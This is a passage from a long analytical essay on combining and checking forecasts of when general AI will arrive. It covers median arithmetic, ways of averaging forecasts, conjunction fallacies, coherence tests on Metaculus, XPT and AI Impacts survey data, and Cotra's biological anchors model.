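Subtracting medians is equally unreliable. In the two-gap example, the first milestone has a median of two years and the second a median of 4.9, a difference of 2.9 years, but the median gap between them is two years. Likewise, the two Metaculus questions on general AI had medians of September 2027 and November 2030 in the second half of 2026, but the roughly three years between those dates are not a forecast of the wait between the two milestones.

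Medians do add up in one case, when a long first gap always comes with an equally extreme second gap. Because the gaps can be related in this way, the second needs a conditional forecast, made for each possible date of the first milestone. In a simple example, a fast world and a slow world are equally likely. In the fast world, the first milestone arrives in 2028 and general AI follows one year later, in 2029. In the slow world, the milestone arrives in 2034 and general AI follows six years later, in 2040. The chance of general AI is then 50 percent by 2032 and still 50 percent by 2036. A forecaster who treats the gap as unrelated to the first date would also allow a slow start with a quick finish and the reverse. That changes the chances to 25 percent by 2032 and 75 percent by 2036, which makes the forecast too confident that general AI will arrive in the mid-2030s.

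The conditional gap can also depend on what the first milestone causes. For example, automated AI research should shorten every later stage, so a gap estimated from the past speed of human researchers would be too long.

### Averaging forecasts of the same event

Combining several forecasts of one event, such as two people's curves for the same milestone, is a different problem. Each method below gives a valid curve, but the curves can differ greatly.

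Averaging probabilities means choosing a date and averaging the heights of the cumulative probability curves at that date. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, a guide to combining disease forecasts by Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), calls this the linear opinion pool. Averaging quantiles means choosing a probability, such as 50 percent, and averaging the dates at which the curves reach it. A third method converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back into a probability, which is equivalent to averaging the log odds.

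Suppose one forecaster's curve centres on 2030 and another's on 2050. For simplicity, both are bell curves with a standard deviation of five years.

| | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 84% | 98% | 99.9% |
| Second forecaster | 0.1% | 2% | 16% |
| Average of probabilities | 42% | 50% | 58% |
| Average of quantiles | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Average of log odds | 8% | 50% | 92% |

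All three methods give a median of 2040, so anyone who saw only the median would miss how much the methods disagree. The probability they assign to 2035 or earlier ranges from 8 to 42 percent. Averaging quantiles also puts 68 percent of the probability between 2035 and 2045, although each forecaster gave that decade only 16 percent.

Howerton and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method assumes about why forecasts disagree. Averaging probabilities treats each forecast as a description of a possible future, so it preserves the disagreement as real uncertainty. The variance of the combined curve is the average variance of the individual curves plus the variance of their means, which in the example gives a standard deviation of 11 years instead of five. Averaging quantiles treats the forecasts as noisy copies of one correct curve, so it removes the disagreement as error.

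Studies of past forecasts disagree on whether it is better to average probabilities or quantiles. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* proves that the two averages have the same mean and that the quantile average is always narrower. In its data on growth and inflation forecasts, averaging quantiles worked better. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, found the quantile average too confident across 49 studies of expert judgment. In 28 of them, a standard test rejected the hypothesis that it was statistically accurate. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, describe similarly mixed results for electricity prices. They propose averaging the cumulative distribution curves along a slanted line, between vertical (averaging probabilities) and horizontal (averaging quantiles), with the angle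 fitted to past data.

There is no past data on the arrival of general AI, so the choice of how to combine forecasts has to rest on why forecasters disagree. Someone who expects general AI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2050 usually have different theories of what current systems lack, rather than noisy measurements of the same quantity. That favours averaging their probabilities, even though this makes the combined curve too wide if every forecaster is well calibrated and their curves differ. If the individual forecasts are overconfident, the extra width can help correct for that.

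### The dispute over log odds

The case for averaging log odds is that averaging probabilities almost ignores differences between very small numbers. In an example from AI Impacts, two people give an event chances of 1 percent and 10 percent. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5 percent, and averaging the log odds gives 3.2 percent. If the first person lowers their forecast to 0.1 percent, the average probability falls only to 5.05 percent, while the log-odds average falls to 1.0 percent. If that person had a good reason for being so confident, averaging log odds makes better use of it.

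*Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that averaging log odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent when they should. In its example, three experts forecast three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50 percent to a different outcome and 25 percent to each of the others. By symmetry, each outcome should get a third, but averaging log odds gives each 32.5 percent, for a total of 97.5.

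For a timeline, the outcomes could be general AI before 2030, general AI between 2030 and 2045, and general AI later or never. If the forecaster applies the method to the cumulative curve, the probabilities add up to 100 percent, with 32.5 percent by 2030 and 67.5 percent by 2045. But the middle period then gets 35 percent and the other two get 32.5 percent each, even though the experts gave the same set of forecasts for each period. The result therefore depends on whether the forecaster combines the probabilities for each period or the cumulative curve.

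Averaging log odds also gives a careless forecaster enormous influence. If two people say 30 percent and a third says one in a billion, averaging their probabilities gives 20 percent, while averaging their log odds gives about 0.06 percent. Averaging probabilities has the opposite weakness, because one high estimate can dominate the result. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined nine people who give a lottery ticket a one-in-100-million chance of winning and one who gives it one in ten. The average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look well worth buying.

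Other commenters reported that on single yes/no questions at Metaculus, both medians and log-odds averages had consistently beaten averages of the probabilities. One of them ran a simulation in which experts followed the same developing story but stopped at different times. Averaging log odds did better because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from the experts with the latest information. The simulation may fairly describe forecasters watching a benchmark score in the last weeks of a year, but it is a worse description of people who disagree about the 2040s, since their extreme forecasts may reflect temperament as much as information.

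Any average of the forecasts is wrong if each forecaster has separate evidence. Suppose two experts start at 50 percent, study unrelated evidence and lower their forecasts to 25 percent. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by three to one. Multiplying the two ratios gives nine to one, so the combined forecast should be 10 percent, lower than either expert's. But AI forecasters mostly read the same benchmark results and news, so multiplying their evidence would count much of it twice.

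### What works on real survey answers

Two of these methods failed when AI Impacts tried them on the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Averaging dates failed because a date can be only a little too early but millions of years too late. When respondents estimated the number of years until there was a 50 percent chance that machines could do every occupation, the average answer was about 784,000 years and the median was 70. Averaging log odds failed because, for nearly every year, many respondents' curves were so close to 0 or 100 percent that they determined the whole result.

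The remaining options were the average and the median of the probabilities. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that under certain conditions the median gives the same curve whether the forecaster takes it across probabilities or across dates, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose arbitrarily between the two. AI Impacts preferred the median for this reason, but had very low confidence that it was better than the average.

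The choice between the median and the average affected the survey's results considerably. The median gave lower probabilities for early dates and higher ones for later dates, so it produced a narrower curve. On full automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, one large group of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100 percent. When opinion divides like this, the average is a probability that few respondents gave, and the median can jump from one group to the other if a few people change their minds. Publishing the range as well is more honest. AI Impacts found that the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1 to 60 percent for the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048.

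### One date for several definitions

All these methods assume that people are forecasting the same event, but public dashboards often combine questions about different events. One from Goodheart Labs, which draws on Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi, had a median of 2031 for AGI in May 2026, with 80 percent of the probability between 2027 and 2043. Questions on these platforms define AGI differently. Metaculus' general-AI question includes assembling a model car, for example, while a Manifold question was about the ability to do any intellectual task that a human can.

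Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of passing a set of tests by 2035 and a 30 percent chance of being able to replace nearly all workers by then. Assume that any AI able to replace nearly all workers would also pass the tests. The average, 55 percent, is too low for the first milestone and too high for the second. It is the right probability only for a third event, in which someone tosses a coin to choose one of the two milestones and AI has reached it by 2035. Nobody can settle a question about that event or score a forecast of it.

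The average also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Adding another question with an easy definition makes the date earlier. If the dashboard removes questions once they are settled, a success for AI would make the timeline longer, because the chance of "AGI by 2035" would fall from 55 to 30 percent on the day AI passes the tests.

Epoch AI gave a similar warning about its own summary of published timelines, whose sources define AGI or transformative AI differently. Its staff weighted the sources by how much they trusted each one, which can reduce the influence of a poor forecast but doesn't resolve the differences in definition.

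It is harder to say whether the 2023 survey's questions about all tasks and all occupations define different milestones. AI Impacts treats them as two wordings of one question and pools the answers, which gives a median of 2073, between the published medians of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. It does so mainly to prevent selective reporting, because six of the seven articles that cited the survey and gave at least one of the two dates gave only the earlier one. Pooling averages out an effect of wording if respondents understood the questions as the same, but if those who answered about occupations were thinking of surgeons and physical work, 2073 is not a forecast of either event.

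A mixed average makes sense for someone who is unsure which definition matters. A planner might think society will have to change either when AI passes the tests or when it can replace nearly all workers, and consider the two equally likely. For that planner, the probability that the change is due by 2035 is 55 percent. The weights then reflect a judgment about the definitions rather than which questions happen to exist.

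### Too much probability on a chain, or too little

Even with the right formula, people are bad at estimating the probability that many things will all happen, and researchers have described both overestimates and underestimates.

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. In *Burdensome Details*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which 68 percent of subjects thought President Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut other spending than to support unwed mothers. The extra detail made the story more believable, although it could only make it less probable.

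People also overestimate the probability of long chains without making such an obvious mistake. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment with bets on coloured marbles. Most subjects would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, which has only a 48 percent chance, than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. They also preferred the even bet to drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red, which has a 52 percent chance. People seem to start from the probability of a single step and adjust too little, so they are too optimistic when every step must succeed and too pessimistic when one success is enough.

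Yudkowsky also described the opposite error, which he first called the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy" and later the "multiple-stage fallacy". People make it when they list many stages on the way to an outcome, give each a moderate probability and multiply these into a tiny number. His main example, in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages, gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75 percent.

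The multiplication itself is not a fallacy, because for any three events

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Each probability after the first has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. For example, a candidate who has won four stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the beginning. The three milestones with a common driver show the same effect. The first has a 70 percent chance, the second has 79 percent if the first happens, and the third has 86 percent if the first two do. Multiplying these gives 47 percent, whereas using 70 percent for all three gives 34 percent.

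Arbital adds that even people who know this rule find it hard to follow, because imagining four victories doesn't change their minds as much as seeing them would. People also avoid probabilities near 100 percent. If ten stages each have a true conditional probability of 95 percent, the chance of completing them all is 60 percent, but a cautious forecaster who writes 85 percent for each stage gets 20 percent. Some of the stages may also be unnecessary. For example, Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the last stage. A sceptic who wants a low estimate can also keep splitting the stages further.

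Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method. One election is weak evidence for such a strong rule, and Arbital concedes that a low forecast may have been reasonable in August 2015. Listing the stages also lets other people find the one they disagree with, which a single overall number doesn't. The method is most dangerous when the list is long, the stages share a common cause, and the forecaster has assigned the probabilities without imagining that the earlier stages had succeeded.

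Whether an estimate is likely to be too high or too low depends on how someone reached it. A detailed scenario might have better coding agents leading to automated research and then to general AI in 2029. Someone who judges that scenario as a whole will probably give it too much probability, while someone who judges the steps separately and multiplies will probably give it too little. A forecaster can try both approaches on the same chain. If the first gives 40 percent and the second 3 percent, the next step is to re-examine each conditional probability by asking what the world would have to be like for the earlier milestones to have happened.

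### Milestones that are neither necessary nor sufficient

The latest-date formula assumes that each milestone is necessary and that together they are sufficient, but few real milestones meet either condition. One reader of *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a forecast by the group Samotsvety, made this point about the adversarial Turing test, which the group had used to define AGI. Judges might still be able to tell AI from a person long after it had transformed the economy. AI that passed the test might also have little economic effect if regulation held it back or if it cost more than human workers.

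The law of total probability, which also underlies updating on a single milestone, can handle milestones that are neither necessary nor sufficient. Let M be the event that AI reaches all three milestones by 2030, and A the arrival of AI that can do nearly all office work by 2032. If the milestones are necessary, P(A | not M) is zero, and if they are sufficient, P(A | M) is 100 percent. Suppose the forecaster instead gives A a 60 percent chance if AI reaches all three milestones and a 15 percent chance if it misses at least one. With P(M) at 47 percent, P(A) is 0.47 × 0.60 + 0.53 × 0.15, or 36 percent. Treating the milestones as both necessary and sufficient would give 47 percent, and treating them as necessary but not sufficient would give 28 percent.

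The two conditional probabilities are the weakest numbers in this calculation because no benchmark measures them. The 15 percent covers every way AI could do the work without reaching the milestones, including ways nobody has thought of. The 60 percent depends on what the milestones leave out, such as reliability over months of work. Someone who puts all their effort into the joint probability and quickly guesses these two may be working on the wrong part of the problem. Raising P(M) from 34 to 47 percent adds about six points to the answer, while then raising P(A | M) from 60 to 80 percent adds more than nine.

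## Checking forecasts against each other and repairing contradictions

The calculations so far take each forecast as given, but forecasts of related events also constrain one another. For example, if one milestone can't happen without another, it can't be the more likely of the two. A set of forecasts is coherent if it is consistent with the laws of probability and the logical relations between the questions. We can check this before any question resolves, so the test works as well on forecasts for the 2040s as on forecasts for next year.

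Forecasts in a Metaculus listing stored in October 2026 appear to contradict each other. The median date for the first weakly general AI was 3 September 2027. On a separate question, the median time between "(weak) AGI" and the first superintelligent AI was 28.1 months. Adding the two puts superintelligence in early January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI, 8 November 2030. But a superintelligent AI should easily meet the general AI question's requirements, which are to hold a two-hour conversation, pass two old benchmarks and assemble a model car.

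### Is the contradiction real?

The sum is suspect because medians don't generally add. The forecast of the gap is wide, with quartiles of 8.45 and 117 months, and the forecast for weakly general AI also has a long right tail. If the two are independent and each follows a smooth curve through its published quartiles, a rough calculation puts the median for superintelligence around the start of 2032, two years later than the simple sum. The chance of superintelligence by 8 November 2030 is then a little above 40 percent, which is below the 50 percent forecast for general AI, so the forecasts are compatible.

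The forecasts become harder to reconcile if a late start usually comes with a long gap, as it might if computing power controlled both. In the extreme case, the medians do add and the ten-month contradiction returns. The lower quartiles then conflict too, because adding 8.45 months to 23 September 2026 puts superintelligence in June 2027, more than nine months before the lower quartile for general AI. The upper quartiles are in the right order, with general AI in October 2036 and superintelligence in August 2039.

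The questions also had different forecasters. About 1,800 people had forecast weakly general AI and 1,900 general AI, but only 357 had forecast the gap. If those 357 mostly expect fast progress, they may also expect general AI well before 2030. Each of them could be consistent, and the contradiction would come from adding their gap to other people's starting date.

Stale forecasts could explain all ten months. By late October, the lower quartile for weakly general AI was already a month in the past. Correcting for the elapsed time, as in the earlier calculation for this question, would move its median to about October 2028. Adding 28.1 months gives February 2031, which is later than the median for general AI.

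Differing definitions may also explain the conflict. Some forecasters may read "(weak) AGI" as a system that can do most jobs and count the time to superintelligence from there. If they count from the general-AI median, superintelligence arrives in March 2033 and the forecasts don't conflict.

The numbers also need to come from the same day. By early December 2026, the general-AI median had moved to April 2030, which is only three months after the October sum. But the median for weakly general AI may have moved too, and combining figures from different dates can create or hide a contradiction. Opinions were changing quickly that autumn. In August, the most bullish of Lifland and colleagues gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, but by 10 November they all thought 2027 likely.

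The listing therefore doesn't show that any forecaster is incoherent. Metaculus could check whether any are by asking the same people for all three forecasts on one day, or by adding a question on the date of superintelligence.

### Simple tests

Other comparisons leave less room for excuses. Four rules cover most sets of milestone forecasts:

- *Harder and easier milestones.* If B can't happen without A, then P(B by t) can't exceed P(A by t) at any date t. Every percentile of B's curve must fall on the same date as A's or later.
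- *Earlier and later deadlines.* The probability of an event by 2100 must be at least its probability by 2070.
- *Exclusive outcomes.* If two outcomes can't both happen, their probabilities can add up to at most 100 percent. If exactly one outcome on a list must happen, the total must be 100.
- *Conditional forecasts.* P(A) must lie between P(A | M) and P(A | not M), because it is a weighted average of the two.

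The October listing passes some of these tests. Forecasters gave a 0.5 percent chance that someone would upload a human mind before AGI and a 4.5 percent chance that someone would do so by five years after AGI. That order is right, because anything that happens before AGI will still have happened five years later. Forecasters also gave an 87 percent chance that the group that develops AGI will belong to a for-profit corporation and an 11 percent chance that it will belong to a government project. If no group can be both, that leaves 2 percent for universities, charities and everyone else.

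Medians can be tested in the same way if the same people answered both questions. If everyone in the group gives the later deadline at least as high a probability as the earlier one, the group's median for the later deadline can't be lower than its median for the earlier one. If it is lower, at least one person contradicted themselves.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT gives a cleaner test than Metaculus because many of the same people answered related questions. It ran for four months in 2022 with 169 participants. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, although other accounts reverse the two numbers. Over four stages, participants forecast alone and then worked in teams, and the organisers gave prizes for persuasive written reasons. Because the long-run questions could not be scored until 2100, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people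 for accurately predicting what other participants will forecast.

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. Over the next few months, the Forecasting Research Institute sent them a follow-up survey that involved no teamwork or rewards for accuracy. Some of its questions overlapped with the tournament's, and others overlapped with one another.

In the tournament, the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" by 2060, with a 90 percent interval from 2035 to 2120. The definition was similar to Metaculus' definition of general AI, except that it required learning the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge instead of building the model car. The 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070 in the follow-up survey doesn't strictly contradict this forecast, because the survey's definition was more demanding.

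The forecasts of whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists are harder to reconcile with the follow-up survey. For superforecasters who also took that survey, a straight line between the 2050 and 2100 forecasts gives about 43 percent by 2070, more than three times the survey's figure for AGI. Bostrom might apply a looser definition than the survey did. The difference could also come partly from who responded, because only about 30 of the 78 superforecasters in the survey had answered the Bostrom question. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 doesn't explain the difference, since it should have made the later survey answers more optimistic about AI progress.

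The clearest contradiction is within the survey. One question was about the chance by 2070 of transformative AI, which the survey defined purely by economic growth of more than 15 percent. Another was about the chance of passing the same growth threshold by 2100, and didn't mention AI.

| Median answer | Transformative AI by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (78) | 3.75% | 3% |
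| All experts (58) | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts (23) | 15% | 5% |

All three groups gave a lower probability to the event that had to be at least as likely as the other. If the same people answered both questions, which seems likely because the group sizes are identical, some people in each group contradicted themselves. One likely reason is that "transformative AI" brings a story to mind, while a growth figure by itself mostly reminds people that the world economy has never grown that fast. This would be another example of the conjunction fallacy, in which added detail makes an event seem more likely.

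People's verbal answers were also inconsistent with their probabilities. About 26 percent of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50 percent chance by 2070, but about 38 percent agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36 and 61 percent. The two extra years can't explain much of the difference. Some respondents probably agreed with the statement because they considered AGI a serious possibility, even though they thought it less likely than not.

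### How the wording moves the date

The AI Impacts surveys of researchers show how much a forecast date can depend on the wording of the question. The surveys randomly assigned respondents to different wordings, so large differences between the groups' answers are almost certainly due to the wording rather than to who answered.

As the first section described, the 2023 survey gave a 50 percent chance of automating all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. But a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person can presumably do every occupation too, so all occupations should become automatable no later than all tasks. Grace and colleagues also found a gap of more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

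The answers show two separate effects before any curves are fitted to them. The table gives the median answer to each 2023 question as AI Impacts reports it.

| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
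| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

On the question about all tasks, people asked when the chance would reach 50 percent said in 20 years. People asked for the chance at 20 years said 30 percent, and they didn't reach 50 percent until 40 years. Answers about retail salespeople were inconsistent in a similar way. The median respondent asked about 2043 gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do the job by then, but about 85 percent of those asked when the chance would reach 50 percent chose 2043 or earlier.

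The difference between tasks and occupations is much larger. At 20 years, the forecast is 30 percent for tasks and 2 percent for occupations. One feature of the survey that Grace and colleagues say may have contributed is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may therefore have allowed for a war or an economic collapse when they answered about occupations, but that seems unlikely to explain most of a 69-year gap.

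The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and retail salesperson, and also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and predict when that would happen. Their date for all occupations could hardly be earlier than the one they had just given for that job. Respondents who were asked about tasks didn't have to think of the hardest one.

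Respondents may also have misread the question. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, although the survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". If specialists reviewing AGI forecasts can make this mistake, some respondents probably did too.

Some answers depend less on wording. Of four versions of a question about AI causing human extinction, or something similarly bad, three had a median answer of 5 percent and one had a median of 10 percent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

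The newest edition of the survey is from 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Comparisons between its dates and those from 2023 should treat each question wording separately, because a change in how many people received each wording could otherwise look like a change of opinion.

### LEAP's question about AGI

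The LEAP survey tried a different wording in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. Respondents also gave the year they expected this to happen, if it did. The system had to be commercially available and satisfy two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
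- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Respondents now give the probability that a majority of panelists will choose an answer, instead of the share they expect to choose it. This avoids a problem with the institute's earlier scenario question that critics pointed out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. But a footnote in the institute's summary describes the system as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. A reader who saw only the footnote would think the forecast was about a more capable AI.

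The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would agree by 2100. Assuming it did, the median year was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80 percent gives an overall chance of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, in about 2057 by linear interpolation. The institute's heading nevertheless gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". The 2057 figure is approximate, since the median probability and the median year may come from different people.

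Two other questions in the same round allow further checks. One used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts on average gave a 35 percent chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, but answers to the AGI question imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. These forecasts could be consistent if AI can matter as much as agriculture without outperforming professionals in every office job. Alternatively, a few very high answers may have raised the 35 percent average without affecting the medians in the AGI question. The institute could settle this by comparing each person's two answers.

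The other check uses METR's time horizon. When the survey began, AI could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80 percent success. The median expert expected the horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which requires it to double about every seven months. But the median expert expected eight hours in 2030, which implies a doubling time of at least two and a half years after the first forecast date. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year and eight hours in 2028, which implies a doubling time of 10 to 20 months between those dates.

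A forecaster could expect a sudden slowdown without contradiction, perhaps because companies run short of computing power. But more likely, many people answered the two questions without working out the growth rate their answers implied. Plotting both answers on one graph would have made the slowdown obvious.

### The unpacking effect

Some contradictions appear because one question lists the ways an event could happen and another doesn't. Psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler studied this in *Support Theory* (1994). One group of students estimated that 58 percent of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Another group estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73 percent. The three categories cover the same deaths as "natural causes", but naming the categories made people think of more deaths.

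The same thing could happen with timelines. Someone might give AGI a 40 percent chance by 2040. If asked separately about AGI from larger language models, from AI that learns on the job and from any other approach, they might answer 20, 15 and 15 percent, or 50 in total. Separate questions about reasons for delay would have the opposite effect. After being asked about regulation, war, a chip shortage and a missing scientific idea, the same person might give AGI after 2040 a total of 70 percent. Their probabilities for AGI by 2040 and after 2040 would then add up to 120 percent.

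This may partly explain the late date for automating all occupations. Thinking about surgeons, salespeople and the last job to be automated means unpacking the ways full automation could be late. AI Impacts could test this by leaving out the questions about individual jobs for a random half of respondents.

Listing the milestones AI hasn't reached may push a forecaster's timeline later before they do any arithmetic, because a list of ten things AI still can't do is also a list of ten possible causes of delay. The forecaster can compensate by also listing ways progress could be faster than expected, and by estimating the probabilities of early and late outcomes together so that they add up to 100 percent. Making the two lists equally long doesn't guarantee balance, but it removes the most obvious source of bias.

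### Repairing a contradiction

A contradiction shows that at least one forecast is wrong but not which one. The best repair is usually to show the forecaster both answers and ask them to reconsider. Someone who gave AI-driven growth a 16 percent chance by 2070 but the same growth a 10 percent chance by 2100 might decide that they had underestimated how much could happen in the extra 30 years, or that the phrase "transformative AI" had led them to give too high a probability for 2070.

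In a prediction market, traders can profit by correcting contradictions. Suppose "yes" costs 40 cents for a harder milestone and 30 cents for an easier one that it requires. A trader can buy "yes" on the easier milestone for 30 cents and "no" on the harder one for 60. The pair costs 90 cents and pays $1 if both milestones happen or neither does, and $2 if only the easier one happens. The trader is certain to gain at least 10 cents, and traders who pursue that profit will push the prices until the contradiction disappears. But if the markets stay open for ten years, a certain gain of 10 cents on 90 is only about 1.1 percent a year, so even an obvious contradiction can persist. Forecasters on Metaculus cannot make this trade.

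When the forecasters aren't available, an analyst can move their forecasts to the nearest coherent set, usually defined as the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. If the forecasts are 40 percent for the harder milestone and 30 percent for the easier one, the nearest coherent set is 35 percent for both.

This repair improves the combined Brier score whatever happens. The table adds up the squared errors on the two questions.

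| What happens | Error before (40%, 30%) | Error after (35%, 35%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both milestones | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| Neither | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| Only the easier one | 0.650 | 0.545 |

The two forecasts can be plotted as a point on a square, with the possible outcomes at three of its corners. The fourth corner, where only the harder milestone happens, is impossible. Coherent forecasts fill the triangle between the three possible corners. Moving a point from outside the triangle to the nearest point on its edge brings it closer to all three corners. The summed error is the squared distance to the corner that turns out to be true, so the move reduces the error whichever outcome occurs. The same argument works for any number of questions.

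The guaranteed gain is often tiny, as in the first two rows. It is larger when only the easier milestone happens, because the original forecasts had rated the harder one as more likely.

A longer chain of milestones may need more than one round of averaging. Suppose the forecasts are 42 percent for the easiest milestone, 40 percent for the next and 50 percent for the hardest. Averaging the last two gives 45 percent each, which is still higher than the 42 percent for the easiest. Averaging all three then gives 44 percent each.

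When probabilities that should add up to 100 percent total more than that, the method subtracts the same amount from each. If AGI before 2035, AGI later and no AGI have probabilities of 50, 40 and 25 percent, the total is 115, and the repaired forecasts are 45, 35 and 20. This works badly for small probabilities. With 70, 42 and 3 percent, the nearest coherent set is 64, 36 and 0, and a logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty if the outcome given zero probability happens. Dividing each number by 1.15 is safer and gives about 61, 37 and 3 percent.

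The analyst can also adjust the more trustworthy forecast less. If the 30 percent for the easier milestone comes from a thousand careful forecasters and the 40 percent for the harder one comes from a dozen, the first might get three times the weight. Both forecasts would then become 32.5 percent. The guarantee now applies only to a Brier score with the same weights, so poorly chosen weights can make the ordinary score worse.

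Making forecasts coherent can still leave them implausible. The coherent forecasts closest to the XPT superforecasters' growth forecasts put the chance at about 3.4 percent both by 2070 and by 2100, which implausibly leaves no chance that such growth will first occur between those years. For tasks and occupations, the repair is a simple average of the two probabilities wherever the curves are in the wrong order. In 2047 the chance is 50 percent for all tasks and roughly 17 percent for all occupations, so both would become about 34 percent. AI Impacts' decision to pool the two wordings follows much the same logic and has the same weakness.

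### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

Contradictions may also indicate who is forecasting carelessly. An analyst can measure how far each person's answers are from the nearest coherent set and give less weight to people whose answers are further from it. This requires each person to have answered several related questions. The XPT has such data, but Metaculus has it only for people who chose to answer more than one of them.

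Evidence from other subjects is encouraging. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski, Olson and colleagues collected extra judgments from each person to measure coherence, repaired the answers, and gave more weight to people whose original answers were more coherent. In their two studies, this improved accuracy by up to 30 percent over a simple average. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami made intelligence analysts' probabilities coherent and then averaged them across people. The two steps together cut the average error by 61 percent, though much of that gain may have come from the averaging.

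These results may not carry over to AI timelines. Researchers could check the answers in those studies soon after collecting them, and the contradictions probably reflected carelessness or confusion about probability. In a forecast for the 2040s, the largest errors are more likely to come from a mistaken view of how AI progresses, which can shift every answer in the same direction. A forecaster can also be coherent without knowing anything about AI. Someone who gives every milestone a zero percent chance by every date will never break the rules, so a method that weights forecasters only by coherence would give this person full weight.

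More thoughtful forecasts can also be coherent but wrong. In the 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI solved one in 2026. A researcher who expected that breakthrough in 2054 and the automation of all tasks in 2060 would have passed every test in this section, and replacing their forecasts with the nearest coherent set would have changed neither date.

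## Feeding milestone forecasts into a timeline model

A forecaster can put smaller forecasts into a model of what causes AI progress and use the model to calculate the overall date, instead of combining milestone dates directly. These forecasts might cover the price of computing power, the amount companies spend on it, or how fast AI's time horizon doubles. Forecasters can check most of them within a few years. The model also links the milestones through their common drivers, so forecasters don't have to estimate separately how likely the milestones are to be late together. However, the overall date then depends on the model's assumptions, and some of these affect it more than any of the forecasts do.

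### Biological anchors

The best-known early model of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It compares the computing needed to train a transformative AI with the amount a developer could afford. Cotra estimated the computing needed from four biological quantities: the computing power of the human brain, the computation a brain does in a lifetime, the computation done over all of evolution, and the amount of information in the human genome. Together they give a very wide probability distribution for the computing needed.

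Three trends then close the gap between what is necessary and what is affordable. Developers spend more on their largest training runs, each dollar buys more computing, and better algorithms reduce the amount of computing that training requires. If spending doubles every s years, the price of computing halves every p years and the requirement halves every a years, the gap shrinks by

1/s + 1/p + 1/a

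doublings a year. Suppose all three take 2.5 years. That makes 1.2 doublings a year, and a thousandfold gap, which is about ten doublings, closes in a little over eight years. If spending doubles only every ten years, closing the same gap takes 11 years.

Cotra's best-guess settings gave a 46 percent chance that the computing needed for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050. Her own median for its arrival was also 2050, and she moved it to 2040 in August 2022.

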